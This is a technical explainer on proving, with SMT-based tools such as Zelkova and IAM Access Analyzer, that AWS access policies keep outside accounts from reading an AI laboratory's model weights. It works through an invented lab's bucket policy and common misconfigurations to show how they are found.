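# Proving that no outside account can read model weights: automated analysis of cloud access policies

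## Cloud accounts, access policies and the isolation claim

Public clouds such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure rent out storage and computers. Customers write access policies, structured documents that set out who may do what to which resource, and the cloud checks each request against them. Automated policy analysis uses software to work out from these policies which requests the cloud would allow, without anyone having to send them. This is useful to AI developers because a model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its capabilities, are files. A developer that keeps them in a public cloud can put them in a dedicated account and write policies to keep every other account out. In principle, it is possible to determine exactly whether the policies do this, but the available tools differ considerably in how much of the question they cover.

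RAND (2024), an American research organisation, made the usual case for guarding weights in particular in a report on how to secure them. Training a frontier model takes computing power, data and algorithmic improvements, but a thief who copies the weights skips all of that and needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It listed 38 ways to steal weights, among them wrongly configured security policies and extra copies in less secure places, and has since extended the framework to the algorithmic insights behind models. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had more than 100 security controls, with two-party authorization for access to weights. In its Risk Report of February 2026, it reported that technical controls stop anyone writing weights to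 storage outside its security perimeter, that privileged cloud identities must authenticate again every hour, and that operations on sensitive resources fail if they come from unapproved networks. Sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers were out of scope. A commentary on the company's next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the same ten notable controls as the February report and notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them. OpenAI made stronger protection of weights one of its requirements for work on its Astra model, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

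### Accounts, principals and roles

In AWS, an account is the unit that owns resources and identities. The nearest counterparts are a project in Google Cloud and a subscription in Azure. A customer with many accounts groups them into an organization to administer them centrally.

A principal is any identity that can make requests, such as a user, a role, a cloud service or the identity under which an AI agent runs. Unlike a user, a role has no credentials of its own. When another principal takes on the role (AWS's term is "assumes"), AWS issues temporary credentials with the role's permissions, and the caller acts as a role session until they expire. According to AWS's (2025) description of the decision procedure, the principal in those requests is the session, and the session's identifier contains the account number of the role. An engineer from one account who assumes a role in another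 therefore appears in those requests as a principal of the second account.

### Policy types, and deny over allow

A policy consists of statements. Each statement has an effect (allow or deny), a principal, an action and a resource, and may add conditions, for instance on the network address the request comes from (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025, *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*). S3, the AWS storage service, keeps files, which it calls objects, in containers called buckets. The action that fetches an object is `s3:GetObject`.

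AWS has several policy types, and the important difference between them for isolating model weights is whether they still apply when the caller belongs to an outside account.

| Policy type | Where it sits | What it does | Does the weights owner's copy bind a stranger's request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource policy | On a resource, such as a bucket or an encryption key | Allows or denies named principals | Yes |
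| Role trust policy | On a role | Says who may assume the role | Yes, if the stranger tries to assume it |
| Identity policy | On a user, group or role | Says what that identity may do | No |
| Permissions boundary | On a user or role | Caps what its identity policies can give | No |
| Session policy | On one set of temporary credentials | Caps what that session can do | No |
| Service control policy (SCP) | On an organization's accounts | Limits the principals in those accounts | No |
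| Resource control policy (RCP) | On an organization's accounts | Limits access to the resources in those accounts | Yes |

AWS denies a request implicitly unless some policy allows it. The only exception AWS lists is the account's root user, who has full access. An explicit deny is a statement that matches the request and has the effect "deny". If any applicable policy contains one, AWS refuses the request, even if other statements allow it. A single correctly written deny can therefore keep outsiders away from a bucket because it overrides any allow that a colleague carelessly adds later.

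The two organization-level policy types, SCPs and RCPs, grant no permissions. According to AWS, when a resource has no resource policy, an action is allowed only if the user's own policies, the SCPs and the RCPs all allow it. AWS also attaches an allow-everything RCP that customers cannot detach, so in practice RCPs restrict access through their deny statements.

### Requests within an account and between accounts

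Within one account, an allow in either the identity policy or the resource policy is enough to grant access to most resources. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes the resulting permissions as the union of the two. A bucket policy that names a single reader therefore does not shut out the account's other principals. An administrator whose identity policy allows all S3 actions, for example, can read the bucket too. For encryption keys and roles, however, the key policy or role trust policy must itself allow access.

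AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* calls the account that owns the resource the trusting account and the caller's account the trusted account. AWS evaluates a cross-account request once in each account and allows it only if both evaluations end in allow. The trusting account must grant the caller access to the resource, and the trusted account must allow the caller to make the request.

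Barnett and colleagues illustrate this with a role called Ace in account 111 and a bucket called Photo in account 222. If the bucket policy admits account 111 but nothing in account 111 gives Ace permission, AWS refuses. It also refuses if Ace has permission at home and the bucket has no policy. If both are in place AWS allows the request, even though the bucket policy names only the account and never mentions Ace: by naming account 111, the bucket's owner left it to that account's administrator to choose who may come. Write I for Ace's identity policy and R for the bucket's resource policy. Their simplified version of the rule, for a role such as Ace, is then

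allow = (no explicit deny) ∧ I allows Ace ∧ (R allows Ace ∨ R allows account 111)

The rule that both accounts must allow access has a weakness, because an outsider writes the policies for his own account. He can give his roles permission to read every bucket, and AWS will let him, since the permission has no effect until a bucket's owner also allows access. Only the owner's policies therefore protect a resource from an unrelated account. Some callers, such as an anonymous reader of a public bucket, have no account policies to check, so they need only the owner's permission.

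### A laboratory with a weights account

An invented AI laboratory has one AWS organization with three accounts. The weights account holds a bucket with the model weights, the key that encrypts them, and one role, `reader`, which can fetch and decrypt them. Only the machines that serve the model, in the same account, assume `reader`. The training account runs the training jobs and has a role, `trainer`, that uploads finished weights to the bucket. The laboratory does not intend `trainer` to read them back. The corporate account holds staff identities and office systems. An outside account, elsewhere in AWS, belongs to a customer with no connection to the laboratory.

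The bucket policy allows `reader` the action `s3:GetObject` and allows `trainer` the action `s3:PutObject`, which stores a file. Policies accept wildcards, so if an engineer wrote `s3:*Object` for `trainer` to avoid listing actions one by one, the training account could also read the weights, provided that its own policies and the key policy allowed it. Such wildcards are common. For example, the sample identity policy in AWS's explanation of cross-account requests contains `s3:*Object*`.

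The isolation claim is that no principal outside the weights account can read the weights. In its basic form it is a statement about requests: for every request whose principal is outside the weights account and whose action reads the weights, the decision is deny. With q for a request and W for the weights account,

∀q: account(q) ≠ W ∧ reads(q) ⇒ decision(q) = deny

Each term in the claim that no outside account can read the weights needs a definition, and a tool that defines one differently proves a different claim. "Outside" has to include AWS services and anonymous callers, which belong to no customer's account. "Read" has to cover every action that returns the contents of the files, including `s3:GetObject` and `s3:GetObjectVersion`, which fetches a stored version of a file. Whether AWS allows a request depends on the policies in force at that moment, so a later edit can make a true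 claim false. It also depends on the policies in the outside caller's own account. The laboratory can neither see nor control those, so it is prudent to assume that they allow everything.

The customer also chooses which accounts count as outsiders. IAM Access Analyzer, AWS's tool for finding external access, treats everyone within its zone of trust as an insider, and according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*, that zone can be either an account or a whole organization. The isolation claim requires the zone to be the weights account, because if the laboratory chose the organization, a bucket policy that let the training or corporate account read the weights would produce no external finding.

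### Why test requests cannot establish it

A laboratory could log in to the corporate account, request the weights and check that AWS refuses. This test is worth doing, but it covers only one of a very large number of possible requests. AWS account numbers have twelve digits and an ordinary (IPv4) internet address has 32 bits, which makes about 4 × 10²¹ combinations before counting role names or other conditions. If the bucket policy contained a forgotten statement, left over from a data transfer, that allowed any principal to read from one address range, AWS would refuse every test from outside that range, and the tests would not reveal the statement.

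AWS can also refuse a test request because of the tester's own permissions rather than the bucket policy. Suppose the bucket policy mistakenly admits the whole corporate account, and the tester uses a corporate role that has no S3 permissions. AWS refuses the request, as it refuses Ace when only the bucket policy allows access. The test passes, even though any corporate administrator could later give a role access to the weights without changing anything in the weights account.

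A proof must cover every possible request. The usual method is to look for a counterexample, which here is an allowed request from an outside account to read the weights. An SMT solver can run this search on the policies as written. It is a program that decides whether any values make a logical formula true, and the formula can involve strings, numbers and other data. If the solver establishes that no such request exists, the isolation claim holds for every request the formula describes, including those nobody thought to test.

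### How strong a claim

The formula rules out direct access, meaning access that an outside principal can get in one request with its current permissions. This is the weakest useful version of the isolation claim and the easiest to check.

Ruling out direct access still leaves open a route that the laboratory would regard as a failure. Suppose the trust policy of `reader` admits a role in the corporate account. An engineer there assumes `reader`, receives temporary credentials and downloads the weights. The principal making the download request is a session of `reader`, which belongs to the weights account, so the formula does not apply to the request and remains true. A stronger claim rules out indirect access too. It holds if no sequence of requests that starts with an outside principal can end in a read, where AWS allows each request given the credentials and policy changes that earlier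 requests produced. Direct access is a sequence of length one, so the stronger claim implies the weaker. The stronger claim is also much harder to check, because the analysis has to track changes of identity and edits to the policies themselves. The lenient rule within an account adds to the difficulty, since an outsider could reach the weights through any role in the weights account with broad S3 permissions, not only `reader`.

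The strongest claim is that nobody outside reads the weights by any means. Policy analysis cannot establish this, because much of the claim does not concern policies. The training account in the example produced the weights and may still have them on its disks. RAND's list of attacks includes this kind of extra, less secure copy, along with stolen credentials, flaws in the access control system, bribery and armed break-ins. A thief with valid credentials for `reader` makes requests that the policies allow, and the analysis will correctly show that `reader` has access. Of RAND's 38 attack vectors, policy analysis bears most directly on one, the incorrect configuration or implementation of security policy.

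### Missed access and false alarms

Even for the weakest claim, a tool can miss access that the policies allow or report access that they do not. An analysis is sound if it never makes the first error and precise if it never makes the second. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "everyone can read this" is sound and one that always answers "nobody can" is precise.

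Barnett and colleagues give an example of each error, both caused by checking policies one at a time and then combining the results. In the earlier example, AWS lets Ace read the Photo bucket. A checker that evaluates only the bucket policy compares the principal 111 with 111/Ace, finds no match and returns "not allowed". If the tool requires both policies to return "allowed", it misses real access by concluding that Ace has none. The false alarm arises when a bucket policy allows a role in the bucket's own account while that role's identity policy explicitly denies the same action. A checker that evaluates only the bucket policy reports access, but AWS would refuse the request.

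For the isolation claim, missing an access is much worse than raising a false alarm. A false alarm sends an engineer to examine a harmless permission, which is tiresome, and dangerous mainly if it happens so often that people stop looking. If the analysis misses an access, the laboratory wrongly believes that no outside account can read its most valuable files. A report with no findings is therefore evidence of isolation only to the extent that the analysis is sound.

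## How one access policy is checked by a logic solver

AWS built the Zelkova engine to search access policies for counterexamples and published its design in 2018. Zelkova translates a policy and a question about it into a logical formula, then passes the formula to SMT solvers. AWS describes Zelkova as an internal service. Customers usually use it through products built on it, such as the check that warns them when an S3 bucket is open to the public.

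*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* describes two earlier methods that customers had tried. Some wrote scripts that search policy text for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard where the principal should be. These scripts are unsound because they don't fully account for what the policy means. Others tried to list every possible request but soon found that there were too many. Researchers had already used solvers on access policies, but the closest earlier work, on a policy language called XACML, searched only up to a fixed bound and could miss a counterexample beyond it.

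### From a statement to a formula

In the formula, the variables p, a and r stand for the principal, action and resource of a single request. Other variables stand for the condition keys, which are named facts about the request, such as the network address it came from (`aws:SourceIp`). The solver can assign any values to these variables, so one formula covers every possible request.

A statement S lists some principals, actions and resources, and may add conditions. It matches a request if all four parts fit:

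match(S) = (p fits a listed principal) ∧ (a fits a listed action) ∧ (r fits a listed resource) ∧ (every condition holds)

The values within one field are alternatives, so a statement that lists two actions matches a request for either. If a policy X has allow statements A₁ to Aₘ and deny statements D₁ to Dₙ, the formula for the whole policy is

X = (A₁ ∨ … ∨ Aₘ) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ … ∨ Dₙ)

A policy's formula is true for a request when at least one allow statement matches the request and no deny statement does. The order of the statements does not matter. If a policy has no allow statement, its formula is false for every request, which is the implicit deny.

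According to AWS's *Conditions with multiple context keys or values*, a request must satisfy every operator and every key in the condition block, but if the policy lists several values for one key, matching any of them is enough. For operators that test for a difference, such as `StringNotEquals`, the value in the request must differ from every listed value, so the encoding must join these tests with "and". Suppose a deny statement applies to callers whose account is neither 111 nor 222. If the encoding joined the two tests with "or", the condition would be true for every caller, since every account number differs from at least one of the two. The formula would then deny access that AWS allows, and the analysis would miss that access.

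### Wildcards, addresses and missing keys

In a policy, `*` stands for any number of characters and `?` for exactly one. Zelkova turns a pattern with up to two stars into simple tests on strings. The careless action pattern from the weights bucket, `s3:*Object`, becomes

("s3:" prefixOf a) ∧ ("Object" suffixOf a)

Checking only how a string begins and ends can accept a string that doesn't match the pattern. The pattern `ab*bc` requires at least four characters, but "abc" also begins with "ab" and ends with "bc", so Zelkova explicitly excludes it. With more stars, the simple tests fail because they don't check the order of the parts. For `a*b*c*d`, tests for "contains b" and "contains c" would also accept a string in which c comes before b. In these cases, and for any pattern with a `?`, Zelkova uses a regular expression, a standard notation for a set of strings.

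Solvers handle the 32 bits of an internet address as a bit vector, a row of bits of fixed length. The range 203.0.113.0/24 contains all addresses that share their first 24 bits with 203.0.113.0. As a constraint, this is

(ip & 0xFFFFFF00) = 0xCB007100

The operation & keeps the first 24 bits of the address and sets the rest to zero. The value 0xCB007100 is 203.0.113.0 in hexadecimal. A solver can compare ranges written in this form. In Backes and colleagues' example, every address that satisfies the constraint for 11.22.33.0/24 also satisfies the one for 11.22.0.0/16, so a condition with the first range is at least as strict as one with the second.

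Not every request includes every key. AWS omits `aws:PrincipalArn`, the caller's full identifier, from anonymous requests. According to AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*, `aws:SourceIp` is missing when the request comes through a VPC endpoint, a private link between a customer's network inside AWS and an AWS service. Zelkova therefore encodes a key as two variables, a Boolean e that is true if the key is present and k for its value. When e is false, the result depends on the operator.

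| Operator in the policy | Result if the key is missing | Constraint for one listed value v |
|---|---|---|
| `StringEquals` | No match | e ∧ k = v |
| `StringNotEquals` | Match | e ⇒ k ≠ v |
| `StringEqualsIfExists` | Match | e ⇒ k = v |
| `ForAllValues:StringEquals` | Match | e ⇒ every value of the key equals v |
| `ForAnyValue:StringEquals` | No match | e ∧ some value of the key equals v |
| `Null` with the value "false" | No match | e |

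The arrow is implication, which is true whenever its left side is false. "Match" here means only that the condition holds. A match helps to grant access in an allow statement and to refuse it in a deny statement.

### Comparing two policies

Zelkova's central operation decides whether policy X permits no more than policy Y, meaning that Y allows every request that X allows. In logic this is X ⇒ Y. To decide it, Zelkova has the solver look for values that make

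X ∧ ¬Y

true. Such values describe a counterexample, a request that X allows and Y does not. If there is none, the solver has proved X ⇒ Y.

AWS illustrates this with school algebra. A solver given the claim x + y > x − y quickly returns a counterexample, such as x = 5, y = −1. If we add the assumption that y is positive, the solver confirms the inequality for every x and every positive y. It does this without trying numbers one by one, and Zelkova likewise checks a policy without listing requests.

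Comparing the policies in both directions gives one of four answers: X is less permissive than Y, more permissive, equivalent, or incomparable, meaning each allows something the other does not. The 2018 version reported the answer without the request that explained it. Backes and colleagues listed returning that request to the user as future work.

A user can also write the question as a policy that sets an upper or lower bound. An upper bound allows everything the owner will tolerate, so the real policy must permit no more than that. A lower bound allows only what must keep working, so the real policy must permit at least that much. The laboratory needs both kinds, because a bucket policy that denies everything isolates the weights but also stops `reader` from serving the model. Both bounds use the ordinary policy language, so the engineer who writes them doesn't need to learn a second notation.

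### The weights bucket, worked by hand

Suppose that the bucket is called `lab-weights`, and write each principal as its account followed by its name. The bucket policy X then has two allow statements:

A₁: p = "weights/reader" ∧ a = "s3:GetObject" ∧ ("lab-weights/" prefixOf r)

A₂: p = "training/trainer" ∧ a = "s3:PutObject" ∧ ("lab-weights/" prefixOf r)

X = A₁ ∨ A₂

For the isolation claim we need an upper bound Y. Backes and colleagues build one for a similar rule, that only requests from one network may fetch files, and the same construction works here. One statement allows trusted callers everything, and another allows everybody any action that has nothing to do with the question:

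Y = ("weights/" prefixOf p) ∨ ¬reads(a)

Here reads(a) has the same meaning as in the isolation claim. Y would be a terrible policy to attach to a bucket, as it lets strangers delete the weights, but it serves only for comparison. A request falls outside Y in exactly one situation:

¬Y = ¬("weights/" prefixOf p) ∧ reads(a)

That is a read by a principal outside the weights account. The solver now looks for a request that satisfies X ∧ ¬Y. Such a request must satisfy A₁ or A₂.

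- If it satisfies A₁, then p is "weights/reader", which begins with "weights/", and ¬Y is false.
- If it satisfies A₂, then a is "s3:PutObject", which is not a read, and ¬Y is false again.

These two cases cover every possibility, so no counterexample exists. The bucket policy gives no outside principal permission to read the weights, whatever the principal's name, address or other attributes.

Now suppose that the engineer has written `s3:*Object` for `trainer`. The second statement becomes

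A₂′: p = "training/trainer" ∧ ("s3:" prefixOf a) ∧ ("Object" suffixOf a) ∧ ("lab-weights/" prefixOf r)

The search finds a request with p = "training/trainer", a = "s3:GetObject" and r = "lab-weights/model-7". The action begins with "s3:" and ends with "Object", so A₂′ allows the request, but Y does not allow it because it is a read from outside the weights account. The check therefore fails, and the request shows which role and action caused the failure.

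The same search finds the forgotten data-transfer statement. That statement doesn't constrain the principal p, so the solver can choose "outside/anyone" for p and an address from the permitted range, such as 203.0.113.0.

The laboratory could repair both faults by deleting the offending text, or it could add a deny statement D that matches exactly the requests in ¬Y. The policy then becomes

X = (A₁ ∨ A₂′ ∨ A₃) ∧ ¬D

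where A₃ is the forgotten statement. Since D is ¬Y, ¬D is Y, and the solver has to satisfy Y and ¬Y together. It cannot, whatever the allow statements contain, so the proof holds for as long as D stays in place.

AWS gives a sample deny of this kind, which compares the key `aws:PrincipalAccount` with one permitted account number. AWS includes that key in every request and sets it to "anonymous" when the caller has not signed in, so a caller cannot avoid the deny by omitting the key. The formula needs an extra constraint that ties the key to the principal's name. If it treats the two as unrelated variables, the solver can return a request whose principal belongs to the outside account but whose account key is set to the weights account. D would not block this request, but no real caller could send it, so the result would be a false alarm.

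### A condition that admits everyone

A mistake with a missing key is harder to spot than a stray wildcard. Backes and colleagues' example uses SQS, the AWS message queue service. A queue policy lets any principal send messages if the key `aws:SourceArn`, which identifies the resource behind the message, equals one particular topic, `mytopic`. The policy's two versions differ only in the operator.

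With `ArnEquals`, the condition becomes

e ∧ k = mytopic

With `ForAllValues:ArnEquals`, it becomes

e ⇒ k = mytopic

If a request has no `aws:SourceArn`, e is false and the implication is true, so the "for all values" condition holds. Such requests are ordinary. According to AWS, the key is present only when a resource triggers one service to call another on the owner's behalf, and a user who calls the queue directly does not supply it. The second policy therefore lets anyone send messages to the queue, while the first does not, even though "for all values" probably sounds stricter to a person. Zelkova's built-in check for world access classifies both correctly.

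A script that looks for patterns would have trouble here. Both versions have a wildcard principal and a condition that names a single source. If the script flags every wildcard principal, it raises a false alarm on the safe version. If it excuses a wildcard principal that comes with a condition, it misses the dangerous one. Someone could add a special rule for `ForAllValues`, but would then need others for `IfExists` and for every other construction with a surprising meaning. AWS describes one of these: the author of a bucket policy wants to shut out a single principal and writes a statement that allows everyone except that principal. As a formula this is

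(Resource = test-bucket) ∧ (Principal ≠ the excluded principal)

which opens the bucket to nearly the whole world, including anonymous callers.

AWS now warns in *Single-valued vs. multivalued context keys* that `ForAllValues` can be too permissive in an allow statement, and tells customers not to use it with keys that have at most one value. For other keys, AWS recommends adding a `Null` test that requires the key to be present. This works because e ∧ (e ⇒ k = v) is equivalent to e ∧ k = v, the ordinary strict condition.

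The weights bucket could have the same fault. Suppose an engineer allows any principal to fetch files from the laboratory's office addresses, and uses `IpAddressIfExists` because plain `IpAddress` had blocked some internal machines that connect through a VPC endpoint. An outside customer could then fetch the files too, even though the policy appears to admit only the office. He can set up a VPC endpoint in his own network, and his requests will arrive without `aws:SourceIp`. The solver finds this by setting e to false and p to "outside/anyone".

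A deny statement that uses `ForAnyValue` does not match when the request lacks the key, so it does not block that request. AWS recommends an explicit `Null` check here too.

### Difficult patterns and the answer "unknown"

Wildcards make the general problem very hard. Backes and colleagues classify it as PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be solved with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and that it is at least as hard as any other problem that can. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, so even a short policy with a few wildcards can, in principle, take a solver impractically long to check.

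Zelkova deals with this by running several solvers at once and taking the first answer. In 2018 these were Z3 and CVC4, both developed by other researchers, and Z3Automata, an extension of Z3 that AWS wrote for regular expressions. Backes and colleagues report that neither Z3 nor CVC4 could determine whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. No such string exists, because every string that matches the first pattern also matches the second. Z3Automata translates each pattern into a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string one character at a time and accepts or rejects it. Complete decision methods exist for these automata.

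Such cases were rare. Backes and colleagues took one million checks that had a satisfying request and one million that had none, and counted which solver finished first. Z3 finished first in about 96% of each group, and CVC4 in nearly all the rest. Z3Automata finished first in 525 of the satisfiable checks and none of the unsatisfiable ones. Their explanation is that, in their experience, an unsatisfiable formula always contains a contradiction among its simple string constraints, as when the action in A₂ had to be both `s3:PutObject` and a read. This is encouraging for a laboratory that hopes to prove isolation, since it needs an unsatisfiable result. The proof may be harder, though, if the allow and deny statements contain many elaborate patterns.

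If every solver runs out of time, or the policy contains a construct that Zelkova cannot handle, Zelkova returns "unknown". A product built on Zelkova must then decide how to treat that result, and treating it as "safe" would make the analysis unsound. *A billion SMT queries a day* (Rungta, 2022) reports that S3 Block Public Access, an AWS feature that rejects public bucket policies, treats a bucket as public if the solver times out. This keeps strangers out, but may also lock out legitimate users who have changed nothing, for instance when a new solver version fails on a query that the old one could solve. AWS therefore kept CVC4 running alongside the newer cvc5 when it added cvc5 to the set of solvers.

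In practice, most questions are quick to answer. In the 2018 measurements, Zelkova answered 99% of one million randomly selected questions within 160 milliseconds, including the time to read the policy and write the answer. That figure describes an early version and a particular mix of questions. Four years later, Rungta gave a range of a couple of hundred milliseconds to tens of seconds. Daily volume has grown from millions of Zelkova calls to about one billion cvc5 solver calls, according to Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*, although the cvc5 count also includes uses unrelated to access policies.

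Cedar, a newer policy language, avoids part of the difficulty because its features were chosen so that a solver can always decide questions about its policies. *Cedar* (2024) claims that no earlier authorization language had a sound, complete and decidable encoding. The policy on the weights bucket, however, is written in the AWS language.

### What the verdict covers

Rungta notes that a correct answer is useful only if someone has asked the right question. The most familiar question is whether a bucket is public, but showing that it is not public is much weaker than proving isolation. Zelkova checks whether a bucket is public by comparing its policy with one that allows anonymous access. AWS explains that a policy which restricts access by source address does not count as public, and *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* adds that the number of permitted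 addresses must stay below a threshold. A bucket policy that let the whole training account read the weights would therefore count as not public. So might the forgotten data-transfer statement, if its address range were small enough. The laboratory has to ask specifically whether outside accounts have access, as IAM Access Analyzer does when it produces its findings.

The proof also concerns only one policy. The comparison takes two policies as input, but the second serves only as the standard against which the first is checked. As Backes and colleagues describe it, Zelkova does not work out what the bucket policy, the identity policies and the organization-level policies allow in combination. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that a separate tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, checks properties across several policy types.

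An outside account needs a grant from the weights account, so a proof about the bucket policy rules out direct access if that policy is the only possible source of a grant. But S3 access control lists can also grant access to buckets and individual files, separately from the bucket policy. All Things Distributed's *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* notes that S3 Block Public Access disables public access control lists, but a list that names one outside account is not public, and a proof about the bucket policy would not cover it. The trust policy of `reader` also needs its own check.

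A failed check is weaker evidence than a passed one, because another policy may still block the request. For example, if the bucket policy lets `trainer` read the weights but a resource control policy denies reads from outside the weights account, AWS refuses the request and the counterexample is a false alarm. The laboratory should probably correct the bucket policy anyway, since otherwise the resource control policy is the only one blocking outside reads.

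## How IAM Access Analyzer finds access from outside an account

Zelkova can check an access policy only against a question that someone has already written down. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues write in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* that this left customers with much of the hard work of deciding which criteria mattered, expressing them as queries and interpreting the results. IAM Access Analyzer, which AWS launched in December 2019, answers the question "who has access?" with a list of findings, instead of giving a yes or no on whether a policy is correct. An engineer no longer has to define a correct policy in advance, only to recognise a finding that shows access that shouldn't be allowed.

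Reviewers can judge each finding separately. If the list includes all the access that the policy allows, and every finding on it is acceptable, then the policy is acceptable too. Reading the policy's statements one by one would not be enough, because any deny statement may cancel part of an allow statement.

The list also has to be specific and short. A list of every permitted request would be exact, but far too long to read.

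### Two networks and two organizations

Backes and colleagues explain their algorithm, stratified abstraction, with a policy that has two condition keys. One is the network that the request comes from (a VPC, a customer's private network inside AWS), and the other is the caller's organization. The policy has three statements:

- Allow any request from the network vpc-a or vpc-b.
- Allow any request from a caller in organization o-2.
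- Deny any request from vpc-b unless the caller is in organization o-1.

With N for the network and O for the organization, the formula is

X = (N = vpc-a ∨ N = vpc-b ∨ O = o-2) ∧ ¬(N = vpc-b ∧ O ≠ o-1)

The possible requests are far too numerous to test one by one, but this policy mentions only two networks and two organizations, so it treats all other networks alike and all other organizations alike. The requests therefore fall into nine groups, and one Zelkova query per group shows which groups have access.

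| | o-1 | o-2 | Any other organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| vpc-a | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| vpc-b | Allowed | Denied | Denied |
| Any other network | Denied | Allowed | Denied |

A list of the five allowed groups would be sound and precise, but longer than necessary. Three of the five cover requests from vpc-a, for which the organization makes no difference. Each condition key also multiplies the number of groups, so five keys with three possible values each would need 243 queries.

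Stratified abstraction avoids this by starting with the broadest description and narrowing it only when necessary. Each candidate finding specifies, for each key, either "any" or one of the constants. The algorithm then uses Zelkova to check whether the policy allows some request that fits the candidate but fits none of the narrower candidates beneath it. If so, the candidate becomes a finding. Otherwise the algorithm replaces it with the candidates one step narrower, and skips any that an accepted finding already covers. In the example it proceeds as follows:

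1. **Any network, any organization.** The only requests that fit no narrower candidate come from another network and another organization. The policy denies these, so the algorithm moves on to four narrower candidates.
2. **vpc-a, any organization.** The policy allows a request from vpc-a by a caller in some third organization. This is a finding.
3. **Any network, o-2.** The policy allows a caller in o-2 who uses some third network. This is a finding too.
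4. **vpc-b, any organization.** The policy denies a request from vpc-b by a caller in a third organization, so the algorithm rejects this candidate.
5. **Any network, o-1.** The policy denies a caller in o-1 who uses a third network, so the algorithm rejects this one as well.
6. **vpc-b, o-1.** This is the only narrower candidate that the two findings don't already cover. The policy allows it and it cannot be any narrower, so it is the third finding.

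The algorithm has made six queries and produced three findings: access from vpc-a, access by o-2, and access from vpc-b by o-1. All three describe access that is allowed, so the reader no longer has to work out the effect of the deny statement.

The summary loses a little information, so the list is not strictly precise. The finding for o-2 includes requests that o-2 sends from vpc-b, even though the policy denies them.

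The weights bucket gives a similar result if its policy contains both faults from before: the careless `s3:*Object` for `trainer`, and the forgotten data-transfer statement that lets anyone at an address in 203.0.113.0/24 read. For reads alone, the constants are `reader`, `trainer` and the address range. The algorithm returns `reader` from any address, `trainer` from any address, and any principal from 203.0.113.0/24. A single counterexample would have revealed only one fault, and the engineer would have had to repair it and search again to find the other.

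### Coverage, irreducibility and minimality

Backes and colleagues define three properties that the list should have. Here, γ(X) is the set of requests that policy X allows, γ(σ) contains those that fit a finding σ, and γ(Σ) contains those that fit at least one finding in the list Σ.

**Coverage** means that every request the policy allows fits some finding:

γ(X) ⊆ γ(Σ)

In the example, the findings for vpc-a and o-2 alone do not cover the policy, because they leave out callers in o-1 who use vpc-b. Coverage is the soundness property applied to a list of findings.

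**Irreducibility** means that a finding is no broader than it has to be. A finding σ is irreducible if the policy allows some request that fits σ but fits none of its narrower versions σ′:

∃r ∈ γ(X) ∩ γ(σ) such that r ∉ γ(σ′) for every σ′ narrower than σ

Whether a finding is irreducible depends on which constants are available. The finding for o-2 is irreducible even though it includes some denied requests, because "any network except vpc-b" is not one of the available descriptions.

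**Minimality** means that removing any finding from the list would leave out some requests. A list that contained both "vpc-a" and "vpc-a with o-1" would not be minimal, because the first finding already covers the second.

The paper proves that the algorithm's output has all three properties. Coverage holds at the start because every request fits the single initial candidate. The algorithm rejects a candidate and replaces it with narrower ones only after Zelkova has shown that each allowed request in it also fits one of them. The accepted findings and the waiting candidates therefore always cover every request the policy allows. When no candidates are left, the findings alone cover all of those requests.

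For isolation, coverage matters far more than irreducibility or minimality. If a list is not irreducible or not minimal, the engineer only has to read findings that are vaguer or longer than necessary. Coverage means that every read the policy allows an outsider must fit some finding, so if no finding admits an outside reader, the policy allows no such read.

The proof assumes that each query returns a definite answer, but in practice Zelkova sometimes returns "unknown". Treating "unknown" as "no" could break coverage. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* states that the service errs on the side of reporting a finding in the rare cases where it cannot fully determine whether a statement grants external access. This preserves coverage but reduces precision somewhat.

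### How well it ran on real policies

To test the algorithm, Backes and colleagues took a random sample of 1,387 policies in use. To focus on difficult ones, they dropped every policy with fewer than ten possible findings, which left 165. These were between 56 and 810 lines long, with a median of 91. On a 2.5 GHz processor, the running time per finding was under 430 milliseconds for all but one policy, for which it was 2,267 milliseconds.

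For 64% of the 165 policies, the algorithm returned at most a fifth of the possible findings, and for 85% it returned at most half. The algorithm had to query 22% of the possible findings for the median policy, and all of them for 15% of policies.

These figures are encouraging about speed and readability, and about 88% of the sampled policies were too simple to include in the test. The figures don't show that the findings are correct, because the researchers, all at AWS, had no earlier tool to compare with and did not check the findings against requests sent to the live service. The case for correctness rests on the proof and on Zelkova's translation of the policy language.

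### Choosing the zone of trust

An external access analyzer reports only access by principals outside its zone of trust, although the algorithm could produce other findings. If the zone were the weights account, the analyzer would therefore omit `reader` from its findings for the weights bucket. The laboratory can see a serious mistake with one choice of zone and miss it with another.

Suppose that an engineer wants to avoid listing accounts one by one, and adds a statement that lets any principal read the files if `aws:PrincipalOrgID`, the identifier of the caller's organization, is the laboratory's own. The statement allows a request if

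org(p) = lab ∧ reads(a)

An organization-wide analyzer reports only callers from other organizations, so in effect it looks for a request that satisfies

org(p) = lab ∧ reads(a) ∧ org(p) ≠ lab

There is none, and the analyzer reports nothing. If the zone is the weights account, the search is for

org(p) = lab ∧ reads(a) ∧ account(p) ≠ W

Any role in the corporate account satisfies this, so the analyzer reports a finding. Both results are correct, and they differ only because the two analyzers define "outside" differently. AWS likewise says that a bucket one member account shares with another produces no finding when the organization is the zone. A laboratory that relied on the organization-wide analyzer could therefore get no findings even though its bucket policy opened the weights to every staff identity whose own account permits the read.

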